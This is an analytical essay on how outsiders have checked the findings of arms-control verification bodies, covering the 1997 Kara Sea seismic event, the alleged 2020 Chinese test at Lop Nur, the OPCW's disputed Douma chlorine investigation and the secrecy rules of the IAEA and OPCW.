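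### The Kara Sea, August 1997

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and an experimental data centre in Arlington, Virginia, began to process recordings from stations the CTBTO would later run. On 16 August 1997 the centre detected a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its test site. Its computers located the event within about an hour, and analysts later confirmed that it was under the Kara Sea, around 100 km from the test site.

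Twelve days after the event, the *Washington Times* accused Russia of cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Spokesmen for the State and Defense Departments said the event had "explosive characteristics". President Clinton was about to send the treaty to the Senate, where opponents could cite an unexplained suspected test as evidence that the treaty was unverifiable.

Two seismologists at Columbia University, Richards and Kim (1997), answered in the journal *Nature*. The nearest treaty station, in northern Norway, had not been working that day, so they used publicly available recordings from KEV, an earthquake research station in northern Finland. KEV had also recorded a Soviet nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya in 1990, which they could use for comparison.

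They first measured the delay between two kinds of seismic wave. Compressional waves travel faster than shear waves, which move the ground from side to side, so the delay grows with distance. It was about eight seconds longer for the 1997 event than for the 1990 test, so the event could not have happened at the test site. They then compared the strength of the waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mostly makes compressional waves, whereas an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, makes relatively strong shear waves. The 1997 recording looked like an earthquake, and its waves resembled those of a known earthquake in 1986. A smaller tremor also followed nearby about four hours later, as often happens after earthquakes.

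The location was the strongest part of the case. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, and a secret nuclear test beneath it would have needed a huge drilling operation that somebody would have seen. Other researchers independently found the same location. Ringdal (1997), at the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR, put the event at least 100 km from the test site but could not determine its depth. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* used data from KEV and a second open station and also placed the event under the Kara Sea.

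The US government took longer, needing more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). On 4 November the CIA published the conclusions of an outside panel, which found that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the test site. The panel would not say from the seismic data alone that the event was an earthquake rather than a non-nuclear explosion. Richards and Kim were more confident on that point, but the panel agreed with them that the event was not nuclear, which was the question that mattered for the treaty.

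The panel also agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya in the same few days, so a tremor nearby would naturally have alarmed analysts who knew about them. The officials' mistake was to remain suspicious after the tremor's location was known.

Outside scrutiny helped the monitors in this case. The Arlington centre had located the event roughly correctly from the start, and academics confirmed this with instruments that the centre did not control. The Pentagon withdrew permission for the centre's director to present the data at a research conference on 25 September. Without the outside seismologists, fewer people would have known that the system had worked.

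In 1997, anyone who doubted Richards and Kim could take the KEV recordings and redo the comparison, and an official who still believed there had been a nuclear test had to explain why the waves arrived when they did. Miller could not have settled the argument about reprocessing plants this way. The IAEA answered that cameras and seals made up for imprecise accounts of nuclear material, and an outsider would have needed records from inside a plant to check this. The two sides have repeated versions of the same positions since 1990.

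Criticism of a method can also only lower confidence in an agency, because it shows what inspectors might miss but not whether they missed it. Separate measurements can show that the agency was right, or clear a wrongly accused state. They would also make it risky for an agency to suppress or alter a recording, since a nearby station may have recorded the same waves. Outsiders can't make these checks for plutonium because they can't measure it from outside a facility.

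### Lop Nur, June 2020

Independent data is much less decisive when the signal is weak. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by decoupling, a way of muffling the seismic signal. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reported that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating the test-ban treaty, which both countries have signed but not ratified. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests. In October 2025 President Trump had announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others.

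The CTBTO said the same day that it had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding (quoted in New Kerala, *US Accuses China of 2020 Nuclear Test, Vows to Resume Own Testing*). Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement in an interview to support China's denial (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

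On 17 February the American official Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The CTBTO (2026) then said that its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, and published coordinates for both. It explained that the network can currently identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not tell from its data what had caused them.

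The two statements are compatible, since a tremor too small to interpret isn't "consistent with" a test. But someone who read only the first could easily think the network had recorded nothing, and China had a few days in which it could present the statement that way. The CTBTO should have mentioned small, unexplained signals from the outset, though it may not have known which ones mattered until Yeaw named a time.

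NORSAR published its own analysis on 19 February. It too found a small signal at 9:18 from the Lop Nur region. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But small earthquakes can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said the same in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

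The location is uncertain as well. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the CTBTO's coordinates are roughly 60 km from each other and more than 100 km from the edge of the Chinese test site. A similar distance from a test site helped to clear Russia in 1997. It is weaker evidence here, because NORSAR warned that the signal was too weak to locate the event precisely.

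The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found nothing conclusive in satellite pictures of a tunnel at Lop Nur. Its *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also checked public earthquake databases, which listed no event at the site on the day of the alleged test, but did list one of magnitude 4.1 about 200 km away, at 6:38 p.m. local time.

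Ivan Kitov, who has written on the CTBTO's data processing for years, searched the treaty network's recordings for faint signals in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026). A standard detector looks for a sudden rise in the strength of the vibrations. Kitov instead compared the recordings with the waves of 76 known earlier events in the region, because a faint signal from the same place should have a similar shape. For 21 to 23 June 2020, the CTBTO's reviewed list had one event in the area, apparently the one that CSIS found, judging by its time. Kitov's method produced 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June.

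Twenty of the 30 candidates occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 GMT, which suggests that many were explosions in mines or other industrial work. Kitov did not know what time the United States had given for the alleged test and did not link any of the candidates to the test. A computer also generated the list, and no analyst had reviewed it. The study is more useful for showing how much happens below the network's normal threshold. In a region with several small events every day, one more is not very suspicious in itself, and a small test could be hard to pick out among them.

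The treaty network can detect explosions smaller than 500 tonnes in some places. Liang cites work suggesting that it might detect an explosion of only a few tons where it has recordings of past tests for comparison. Lop Nur should be such a place, since Dengler (2026), in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, maps ten documented Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996. However, the network could detect an explosion without being able to identify it.

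When an event is large enough, seismologists can usually tell whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of Chinese nuclear tests. The 2020 signal was about two units of magnitude smaller, which means its waves were roughly a hundredth of the size.

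Better analysis of the 2020 recordings might show whether an explosion caused the signals, but it would not show that the explosion was nuclear, because chemical explosives produce the same kinds of waves. Radioactive gas is the usual proof, but a deep test may leak very little of it, and the gases that inspectors look for would have decayed long before 2026.

Nobody can work out the size of the supposed test either. Dando estimated that a magnitude of 2.75 would mean perhaps tens of tons of TNT if the explosion was not muffled. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, found that a cavity in hard rock like that at Lop Nur could make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller. A signal that suggests 10 tons could therefore come from an explosion of anywhere between 10 and 400 tons. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) notes that even experiments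 that release very little nuclear energy would violate the treaty, and some of those would be too small for any seismometer outside China to detect.

The United States may know more than it has published. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it had other intelligence. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, took the accusation seriously, partly because China has been so active at Lop Nur in recent years. But outsiders can test only the public evidence, which supports neither Yeaw's near-certainty nor China's claim that the charge is groundless.

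An on-site inspection might find a cavity or a new tunnel, but the treaty allows one only after it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it. In the meantime, the US government set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to get better at detecting muffled tests, as Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*. The NRDC's scientists had done much the same in Kazakhstan 39 years earlier, but they published their findings. If the US government releases its recordings, academics could use them to reassess the signal from 2020.

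### Who can get the treaty network's data?

In 1997 many academics who wanted to study the Kara Sea event could not obtain the treaty network's recordings, which is partly why an open station in Finland became so important. Access has improved since then, but the data is still not fully public.

The CTBTO provides its recordings and lists of events to the governments that have signed the treaty. Each government normally receives them through a national data centre, such as NORSAR in Norway, and decides which of its own researchers may use them. Researchers can also apply to the CTBTO itself, through its virtual Data Exploitation Centre. They describe their project and sign a free contract that sets conditions on how they use and share the data. Some of the network's stations also send recordings to public earthquake archives, which anyone can use without permission.

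The arrangements suit a long research project better than a fast-moving dispute. NORSAR could publish two days after Yeaw named a time because it already had the data and the staff. A university seismologist without access to that data would probably have had to rely on public stations. Researchers who apply to the CTBTO also have to ask the agency for what they need to check its work, which they can avoid by using public archives.

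States can interfere earlier in the process because the stations are on their territory. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, reports that the US State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to data from Chinese stations. Stations in neighbouring countries can partly compensate, as the one in Kazakhstan did, but they are farther away and miss the faintest signals.

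The work can also be dangerous. Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist, published studies of how to tell North Korea's nuclear tests from earthquakes. Chinese security officers arrested him at Beijing airport in November 2024, after he visited family and lectured at two universities. Landay reported in July 2026 that Chen was still awaiting trial for espionage and that, according to his wife, officials had interrogated him about his research more than 100 times.

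The US State Department and an Air Force laboratory had paid for that research, which might make any government suspicious. But an adviser to the family said that Chen had never done classified work and had worked with Chinese academics on publicly available Chinese data. The adviser believes that China wants Chen's expertise to hide its own tests better, though this is speculation. Human-rights groups say that Chinese law lets the authorities retroactively declare public data secret, so a researcher who legally downloads a recording can't be sure that keeping it will stay legal.

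## What happened when outsiders disputed the OPCW's findings on Douma?

People who doubted the OPCW's findings on a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma had much less evidence than the seismologists did. The OPCW held the samples and Syria held the weapons, so outsiders had to rely on photographs and leaked documents.

The attack came on the evening of 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against Douma, the last rebel-held town in the eastern Ghouta district outside Damascus. In one apartment building, a yellow gas cylinder lay on a rooftop balcony with its nose in a hole in the floor, and dozens of people lay dead on the storeys below. In another building, empty at the time, a similar cylinder lay on a bed under a broken roof. The rebels agreed to surrender the next morning. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian military sites in response to the attack.

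The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission did not enter the two buildings until 21 and 25 April. By then Russian military police were guarding them, and somebody had turned the rooftop cylinder and removed most of the metal frame found beside it. The mission reported on 1 March 2019 that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It found no nerve agent and thought the gas might have come from the two cylinders. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* points out that the mission's task did not include deciding who was responsible.

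### The leaks

About ten weeks later, an internal document appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, whose members argued that rebels had faked chemical attacks. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), the document was dated 27 February 2019 and titled as an engineering assessment of the two cylinders. Its author, OPCW inspector Ian Henderson, thought it more likely that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. That would mean the rebels, who held the town, had staged the scene.

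Henderson wrote only of probabilities. The Working Group nevertheless declared it "beyond reasonable doubt" that the attack was staged, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026). The blogger Brian Whitaker, who wrote the article, is a persistent critic of such claims.

The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said that the mission had left out Henderson's assessment because it "pointed at possible attribution", as SABC News reported. The OPCW told Henderson to give it to a new team with the power to identify culprits. Arias's explanation was not very convincing, because the mission had commissioned three other engineering reports on the cylinders and used them in its own report. It is hard to see why those fell within its mandate but Henderson's did not.

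In October 2019 another former inspector, Brendan Whelan, spoke to an invited panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". Whelan was a chemist and the main author of the mission's first draft. The Courage Foundation, an organisation close to WikiLeaks, had arranged the meeting. The panel, which included the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, announced that Whelan had convinced all of its members. Other people could not judge for themselves, because WikiLeaks published none of the documents until late November and then released them over several weeks.

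Whelan's draft, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), dates from June 2018 and ran to more than 100 pages. The OPCW published a 34-page interim report from it in July. Al-Bab notes that the draft listed "a non chemical-related event" as one possible explanation of the deaths, alongside a chemical attack, and did not choose between them. Before the leak, press accounts had reported Whelan as saying that the draft described Douma as a non-chemical event.

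The two sides also disagree about how the draft became the interim report. Aaron Maté has championed the inspectors for years in The Grayzone, an American website. In *OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe* (2026), he writes that senior officials prepared a substitute that wrongly claimed evidence of chemical weapons use, and that Whelan stopped it with an email of protest. The OPCW says that the drafters, including Whelan, agreed in writing to the published version. Both accounts could be true if the protest led to a compromise.

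In February 2020 an internal inquiry found that Henderson and Whelan had broken the OPCW's confidentiality rules. In January 2023 the new investigation team blamed the Syrian air force. Its report, OPCW (2023), concluded that at least one helicopter from Dumayr airbase had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from the one on the balcony had killed 43 people. The team belonged to the same secretariat as the mission, but it consulted ten outside experts and specialists and set out to test the claim that the attack was staged.

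### Did the cylinders fall from the sky?

The cylinder in the bedroom was harder to explain. It had supposedly smashed through a reinforced concrete roof, yet its valve was still attached and the floor had no hole. The hole in the roof was also diagonally across the room from the bed where the cylinder lay.

The team's ballistics expert calculated that a cylinder landing flat would have had to hit the roof at a speed of at least 50 to 60 metres per second to break through, or 72 if the concrete was stronger than assumed. At about 125 metres per second, it would have damaged the floor as well. The intact floor is therefore consistent with a drop from an aircraft flying below about 1,000 metres.

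These figures do rule out the idea that someone threw the cylinder from a neighbouring building. The tallest was 16 metres above the damaged roof. Without air resistance, the speed of a falling object is

*v = √(2gh)*

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and *h* is the height of the fall. Sixteen metres gives about 18 metres per second, and an object at that speed has only an eighth of the energy it would have at 50. To reach 50, it would have to fall about 130 metres. When outside institutions dropped replicas from 16 metres onto a copy of the roof, the cylinder did not go through.

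If somebody placed the cylinders by hand, something else must have made the holes. Critics suggested earlier shelling, but the ballistics expert found that the damage at both sites did not match an explosion. On the balcony, the steel bars in the concrete bent inwards, and scrapes on the cylinder's paint matched the grid of a metal mesh. The mission's three consultants all concluded that this cylinder made the hole it was lying in. With its frame and a full load, each cylinder would have weighed nearly 300 kg. Anyone staging the scene could have used an empty one, but would still have had to get it upstairs, flatten or dent it convincingly, and match it to a hole.

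The frames had fins and wheels like those on cylinders from three earlier chlorine attacks in Syria. The team treated this as supporting evidence, not proof, because a frame can show what a weapon was made for but not how it got into a bedroom.

Another objection was that two similar weapons had landed so differently, one nose first and the other flat. A trajectory specialist simulated almost 80,000 drops. In two of these simulations, the cylinders fell from 175 metres at the same forward speed and rate of rotation, and differed only in their tilt on release. At 101 degrees the cylinder landed flat, and at 105 degrees it landed on its nose. Because the outcome depended on a difference of four degrees, the simulations show only that both landings could have resulted from a single helicopter flight.

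Some details remain uncertain. The rooftop cylinder may have hit a wall before the balcony floor, in which case nobody can calculate how far it fell. The experts said only that it was "possible" that the bedroom cylinder bounced off the floor and onto the bed. Someone might also have moved it there afterwards, which would not by itself show that the attack was faked.

Outside analysts had studied the scene long before the OPCW's second team did. Within days of the attack, Bellingcat had counted at least 34 bodies in the apartment building. Its *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) compared the mission's findings with this count and other open-source evidence. In 2018, Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, built a three-dimensional model of the balcony with the *New York Times*, using videos and photographs. They concluded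 that the cylinder had come from the air. But footage can't show how strong a roof was or what was in the dust, and these analysts relied on many of the same images as the OPCW.

On balance, the evidence for an air drop is much stronger than the evidence for placement by hand. Nobody can examine the cylinders again. Syria moved them in 2018 to what it called a secure location, and in July 2021 told the OPCW that an airstrike had destroyed both.

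### Chlorine gas or bleach?

Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours, so the mission looked for the compounds it leaves behind. The term "reactive chlorine" in the mission's report covers both the gas and household bleach, so critics suggested that someone had splashed bleach around. Whelan also complained to Arias that the levels of one group of compounds, trichlorophenols, were no higher than one would expect in the natural environment.

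The 2023 investigation relied heavily on a related compound, tetrachlorophenol, which is a phenol with four chlorine atoms. Phenols occur in many materials and can pick up chlorine atoms, but each atom makes the next harder to add. Bleach can add three, but according to the team's chemist, adding a fourth takes chlorine gas, and no published study has shown bleach doing it. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room below the balcony, and on a pillow cover and flakes of wall paint in the bedroom.

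Some wood preservatives also contain tetrachlorophenol, but as a minor impurity in a five-chlorine compound, which the laboratories did not find with it. Nor did they find reportable amounts of chlorinated phenols in a control sample of concrete taken 20 metres from the entrance to the apartment building. This largely answers Whelan's point about natural levels, although it relies on a single control sample. In its discussion of the chemistry, the team described exposure as high or low without giving the measured concentrations, which a chemist would need to check the ranking.

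The concrete sample is weaker evidence because someone outside the OPCW collected it the day after the attack, it reached a laboratory only on 24 July, and the team had to reconstruct who had held it in between. But OPCW inspectors took the pillow cover and the paint themselves, from a building guarded by Russian police, who had no obvious reason to add traces of chlorine.

Another clue was that wood samples from both buildings contained bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol, which both form when pine and other conifers are exposed to chlorine gas. Scientists had not described this combination before the attack and learned of it through the OPCW's own investigation, so anyone faking the evidence could hardly have known to imitate it. For the same reason, other chemists had had little chance to test whether it is a reliable marker.

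Bleach is therefore a very poor explanation for the results. To reproduce them, someone would have had to treat concrete, cloth, paint and timber with different solutions in two buildings while the town was under bombardment, and guess which pieces the inspectors would take.

### How the victims died

The critics have a stronger case about the victims' symptoms. In June 2018 members of the mission, including Whelan, travelled to Germany to consult military toxicologists. According to leaked documents that Maté describes, the Germans said the deaths did not look like chlorine poisoning. The victims seemed to have collapsed almost at once, in piles in the middle of rooms, without trying to escape. They had also foamed heavily at the mouth and nose. A nerve agent could explain this, but the laboratories had found none. The head of the OPCW's laboratory recorded that the experts had raised the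 possibility of a staged attack.

The March 2019 report mentioned neither the Germans' opinion nor the meeting. In the later court case over Whelan's punishment, the OPCW confirmed that the report had not included information from toxicologists. It did not concede that the omission was improper or that the Germans were right, though Maté presents the confirmation as an admission of censorship.

The 2023 team gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to a different toxicologist, who found them consistent with a sudden, very large release of chlorine. Chlorine often kills slowly, but it can kill within minutes above 400 parts per million, and the team estimated a concentration of at least 1,000. In two computer models of the building, gas poured down through the hole and blocked escape from the third floor after about 20 seconds and from the second after about a minute.

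Many residents were sheltering in the basement from conventional bombs. Syrians had learned to climb to higher floors during a gas attack, because chlorine is heavier than air and sinks. This time the gas came from the roof, so some residents probably climbed towards it. Arias later told the Security Council that both the basement and the upper floors "were lethal places to stay", according to UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

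The team also considered whether the victims had died elsewhere. It saw no wounds in the images, and the bodies that rescuers carried out in the early hours were fully stiff, which suggested the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. That fits the time of the attack but cannot show where they died.

Maté objects that the new toxicologist saw only selected witness accounts and ignored the foaming. He is wrong about what the toxicologist saw, since the OPCW lists videos and photographs among the material assessed. The team itself attributed the foam to chlorine reacting with moisture in the body. But the team's section on symptoms does not discuss the Germans' opinion. It also lists pinpoint pupils, which doctors usually associate with nerve agents, without explaining how chlorine would cause them.

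The team acknowledged that none of the symptoms is unique to chlorine and that its conclusion depended on combining them with the other evidence. This approach is reasonable, and the chemical evidence gives the conclusion considerable support. But specialists chosen by the OPCW told it that chlorine did not fit the symptoms, and the OPCW has not published an explanation of why they were mistaken.

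Other critics attacked the mission's reasoning more generally. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* criticised the 2019 report for considering no competing explanation and for merging all the testimony into one account without analysing the contradictions. Nearly five years after the attack, the 2023 investigation did take competing explanations seriously.

### How the OPCW treated its inspectors

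Henderson and Whelan disputed the OPCW's finding about chlorine and also complained about what happened to people who questioned it. Supporters and opponents have tended to conflate the two complaints, but the OPCW could be right about the chlorine and still have treated Henderson and Whelan unfairly.

The February 2020 inquiry was not fully independent, although the OPCW emphasised that it had used outside investigators. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) told member states that Arias had put her in charge and that two external investigators had assisted her. They interviewed 29 witnesses. Henderson declined to take part, and Whelan replied with questions about the procedure.

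Arias then told member states that the two men's conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reports that the inquiry found Henderson had not seen all the interviews and laboratory results. It also found that Whelan had never left the command post in Damascus, and that his time at the OPCW ended before the mission did most of its work. These are good reasons to treat their views with caution, but they don't refute a calculation about concrete. It was a little unfair to criticise Whelan for knowing too little when, by his account, managers had kept documents from him.

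Whelan (2026) describes months of trying to reach Arias. He wrote in March and April 2019 about the missing toxicology and got a reply in June reminding him of his duty of secrecy. In August he asked two former colleagues to help, and Arias's chief of cabinet told them that the "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person". Whelan points out that this official had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria over Douma. This is his own account, but he quotes correspondence that the OPCW gave to the court.

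The OPCW had grounds for concern because its witnesses had spoken on condition of anonymity, some of them under threat, and Whelan had shown internal material to a panel of outsiders. The inquiry lacked the evidence to conclude that he had leaked Henderson's assessment, but Arias censured him for other disclosures and barred him from working for the OPCW again.

Whelan appealed to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal set aside the OPCW's decisions and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had sought in damages, plus €2,000 in costs. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process. Almassian supports Whelan and Al-Bab does not, but both say the judges did not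 rule on what happened in Douma.

Whelan's complaint about his treatment has therefore succeeded at least on procedure. His complaint about the omitted toxicology is partly justified, because the OPCW has confirmed the omission. Neither result shows that the attack was staged. Whelan has written that his first letter to Arias was about bias in the investigation and did not dispute that a chemical attack might have happened.

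### What Russia and Syria did with the dispute

Russia took its position long before any inspector dissented. On 9 April 2018, two days after the attack, its defence ministry announced that its representatives had found no trace of chemical weapons in Douma. When the mission reported the following year, Russia said that the White Helmets had staged the attack, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma*.

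The leaks then gave Russia arguments from inside the OPCW, though it may have had some of them before they became public. Al-Bab reports that on 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before Henderson's assessment was published, Russia sent the OPCW a letter making strikingly similar points about the cylinders. The similarity is suspicious, but two engineers looking at the same photographs could independently raise the same points.

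In January 2020 Henderson gave a statement at an informal meeting that Russia held for members of the Security Council. According to a summary in a United Nations (2020) document, he said that he was not a whistleblower, that he held the OPCW in the highest regard, and that science and engineering should settle the matter. Maxim Grigoriev, the head of a Russian foundation, also presented his own investigation of the alleged attack. Diplomats therefore heard Henderson's careful doubts as part of a Russian case that made much stronger claims.

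Syria also questioned how the OPCW had treated the inspectors. In April 2020, the Syrian Mission to the OPCW asked a series of questions about the leak inquiry in its *Note Verbal* (2020) and requested that the OPCW publish them on its website. Asking how an agency has treated its staff is legitimate, even for a government accused of gassing its own people.

But neither Syria nor Russia helped find the answers. Syria refused to admit the 2023 team, never shared the results of the investigation it said it was carrying out, and lost the cylinders while they were in its custody. When the OPCW asked Russia for evidence in January 2022, Russia sent none and replied that the team had no legal authority.

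A leaked fragment can also mislead people who don't know its context. In April 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England, Russia's foreign minister read from a confidential laboratory report that mentioned BZ, an incapacitating agent that Western armies had once held. He suggested that BZ was the real poison. The OPCW explained within days that the BZ came from a control sample it had sent to check the laboratory's work. This gave outsiders a specific explanation to assess, whereas on Douma the OPCW took years to reply in similar detail.

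None of this makes Henderson or Whelan wrong. Iraq had a motive to accuse UNSCOM's inspectors of spying, and some of the accusations were true. The United States, Britain and France also had a stake in the findings on Douma, because they had bombed Syria before the inspectors reached the buildings. Some Courage Foundation figures hold odd opinions about the September 11 attacks, but those opinions don't affect the engineering question of how fast a cylinder must fall to break a roof. An accused state's enthusiasm for a critic is a reason to check the criticism carefully and to ask whether the state is withholding evidence that would test it.

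### Since the fall of Assad

Some witnesses became freer to speak after Assad fled in December 2024. In January 2025 three medics who had treated victims in Douma told the news agency AFP that Assad's security services had pressured them into giving false testimony to international investigators. Their accounts support the 2023 team, which had received reliable reports of threats against medical staff. They also weaken earlier denials by people living under Assad's control, though witnesses may also feel some pressure to please the new government.

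By May 2026 OPCW inspectors had also visited more than 20 suspected chemical weapons sites across Syria and interviewed former weapons experts. Syria's new authorities had handed over 37 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, which the OPCW was still analysing. If flight orders or stock records from April 2018 survive, they would be much better evidence of who dropped the cylinders than another simulation.

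### What the OPCW could have published, and when

The OPCW had to keep witnesses' names secret, but much of the dispute was about physical evidence such as concrete, paint and steel. The agency could have released the measured concentrations for each sample, the detection limits and the control results with its interim report in July 2018. Chemists could then have tested the claim that chlorinated compounds were present only at natural levels before it became an accusation of fraud.

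In March 2019 the OPCW could have published the three engineering reports with the experts' names removed. According to an OPCW footnote, the reports were still not public in 2023. The OPCW could also have included a paragraph stating that some toxicologists thought the deaths were not consistent with chlorine, and explaining why the mission disagreed. That paragraph would probably have done more than anything else to prevent accusations of a cover-up.

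After Henderson's assessment leaked in May 2019, the OPCW responded with an explanation about mandates. A technical reply within a few weeks would have been more useful, and it could have included full measurements and scans of the cylinders, which still existed at the time. Outsiders waited until January 2023 for the drop tests and simulations.

The 2023 report was a considerable improvement. It gives the cylinder's estimated mass, diameter and centre of mass, so an engineer can rebuild the trajectory model and look for errors. The strength of the bedroom roof is still an assumption, and changing that assumption can move the minimum impact speed from 50 to 72 metres per second. If the building is still standing, the OPCW could now ask Syria's new government for permission to test the concrete, then publish the result.

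## What do verification agencies keep secret, and how can outsiders check them anyway?

Agencies keep information secret for several reasons, and the reason largely determines who could safely see it and when. For example, the OPCW's measurements from Douma were safer to publish than the names of its witnesses.

Weapon designs need the longest protection. Knowing the amount and arrangement of plutonium in a warhead could help another state build one, and the NPT forbids nuclear-armed states from giving such help, even to inspectors. Trade secrets, such as a chemical company's production process, lose value as the technology ages. Governments that share intelligence want to hide its source, because a photograph can reveal what a satellite can see. Inspection plans are sensitive mainly before the visit, since a state that knew the date could move evidence beforehand. Disclosing personal data,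 such as a witness's identity, can endanger that person for life.

How well the inspectors did their job belongs in none of these groups, but agencies often keep that secret too.

### The rules

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids the director-general and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. This duty is subject to their responsibilities to the IAEA. Iran's ambassador quoted the article in a letter demanding stricter secrecy but replaced this qualification with an ellipsis. The IAEA circulated the letter as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Later that year, Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2021), included the qualification when it quoted the article.

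The letter also quotes Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows a model known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 5 of the model, the IAEA must take "every precaution" to protect secrets and may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except that it may give specific information to its governing council and to staff who need it. It may also publish summaries about nuclear material, but only if the council decides to and the states concerned agree. Under rules the council adopted in 1997, a state can ask the agency to classify a document, and the agency then can't declassify it without that state's consent.

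The OPCW's confidentiality rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. It covers information handling, staff conduct, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections, and breaches. The director-general investigates suspected breaches, as happened after the Douma leaks. Disputes involving both a member state and the organisation go to a Confidentiality Commission, whose members come from all the world's regions. Iran wanted the IAEA to set up a similar body. Such a commission deals with leaked secrets, but neither agency has an equivalent body that hears outsiders' complaints about too much secrecy.

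### What the agencies publish

The table shows the usual practice, though both agencies make exceptions.

| Who can see it | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The annual Safeguards Statement; some reports on Iran | Reports of the conference and the Executive Council; edited reports on chemical attacks |
| Member governments | The Safeguards Implementation Report; records of the governing council | Members' declarations; presentations to the council |
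| Almost nobody outside the secretariat | Inspection files; plant designs | Witnesses' identities; inspectors' raw notes |

The IAEA's Safeguards Statement contains some totals and the agency's conclusions about each group of states. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors carried out more than 3,000 activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations that year. These totals show how much inspectors did, but not how often they failed to do what they had planned.

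That information goes into the Safeguards Implementation Report, which the secretariat sends to the governing council each year. Outsiders learn what is in it only when it leaks or when a government describes parts of it in public. In June 2026, for example, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) mentioned that the agency had been unable to draw any conclusion about material at several Iranian plants.

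At the OPCW, Walker has asked for the release of every member's original declaration of its chemical weapons. The eight states that declared stockpiles have destroyed them all, more than 72,000 tonnes, so there is little military reason left to keep the declarations secret. Some details, such as production methods, would still need protection, but historians could use the rest to compare what states declared with what was later discovered.

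### Cooperation or cover?

The main argument for secrecy is that states would let inspectors see less without it. The history of the Additional Protocol, the 1997 agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, offers some evidence for this. According to Iran's letter, the committee that drafted the protocol assumed that the agency would tighten its confidentiality rules at about the same time, so states do seem to have accepted wider access in exchange for more secrecy.

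But that trade concerned the states' own secrets, and the agency can report on its performance without revealing them. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) shows how much performance data the restricted report used to contain. Olli Heinonen once ran the IAEA's safeguards department and later joined the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. In 2000, 276 facilities held material that a state could use in a bomb without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Inspectors fully met their goal for detecting the loss of a significant quantity at 88% of these facilities, partly met it at 7%, and missed it at the other 5%, or about 14 facilities. A missed goal means that inspectors had not done enough checking to be confident, not that anything was stolen.

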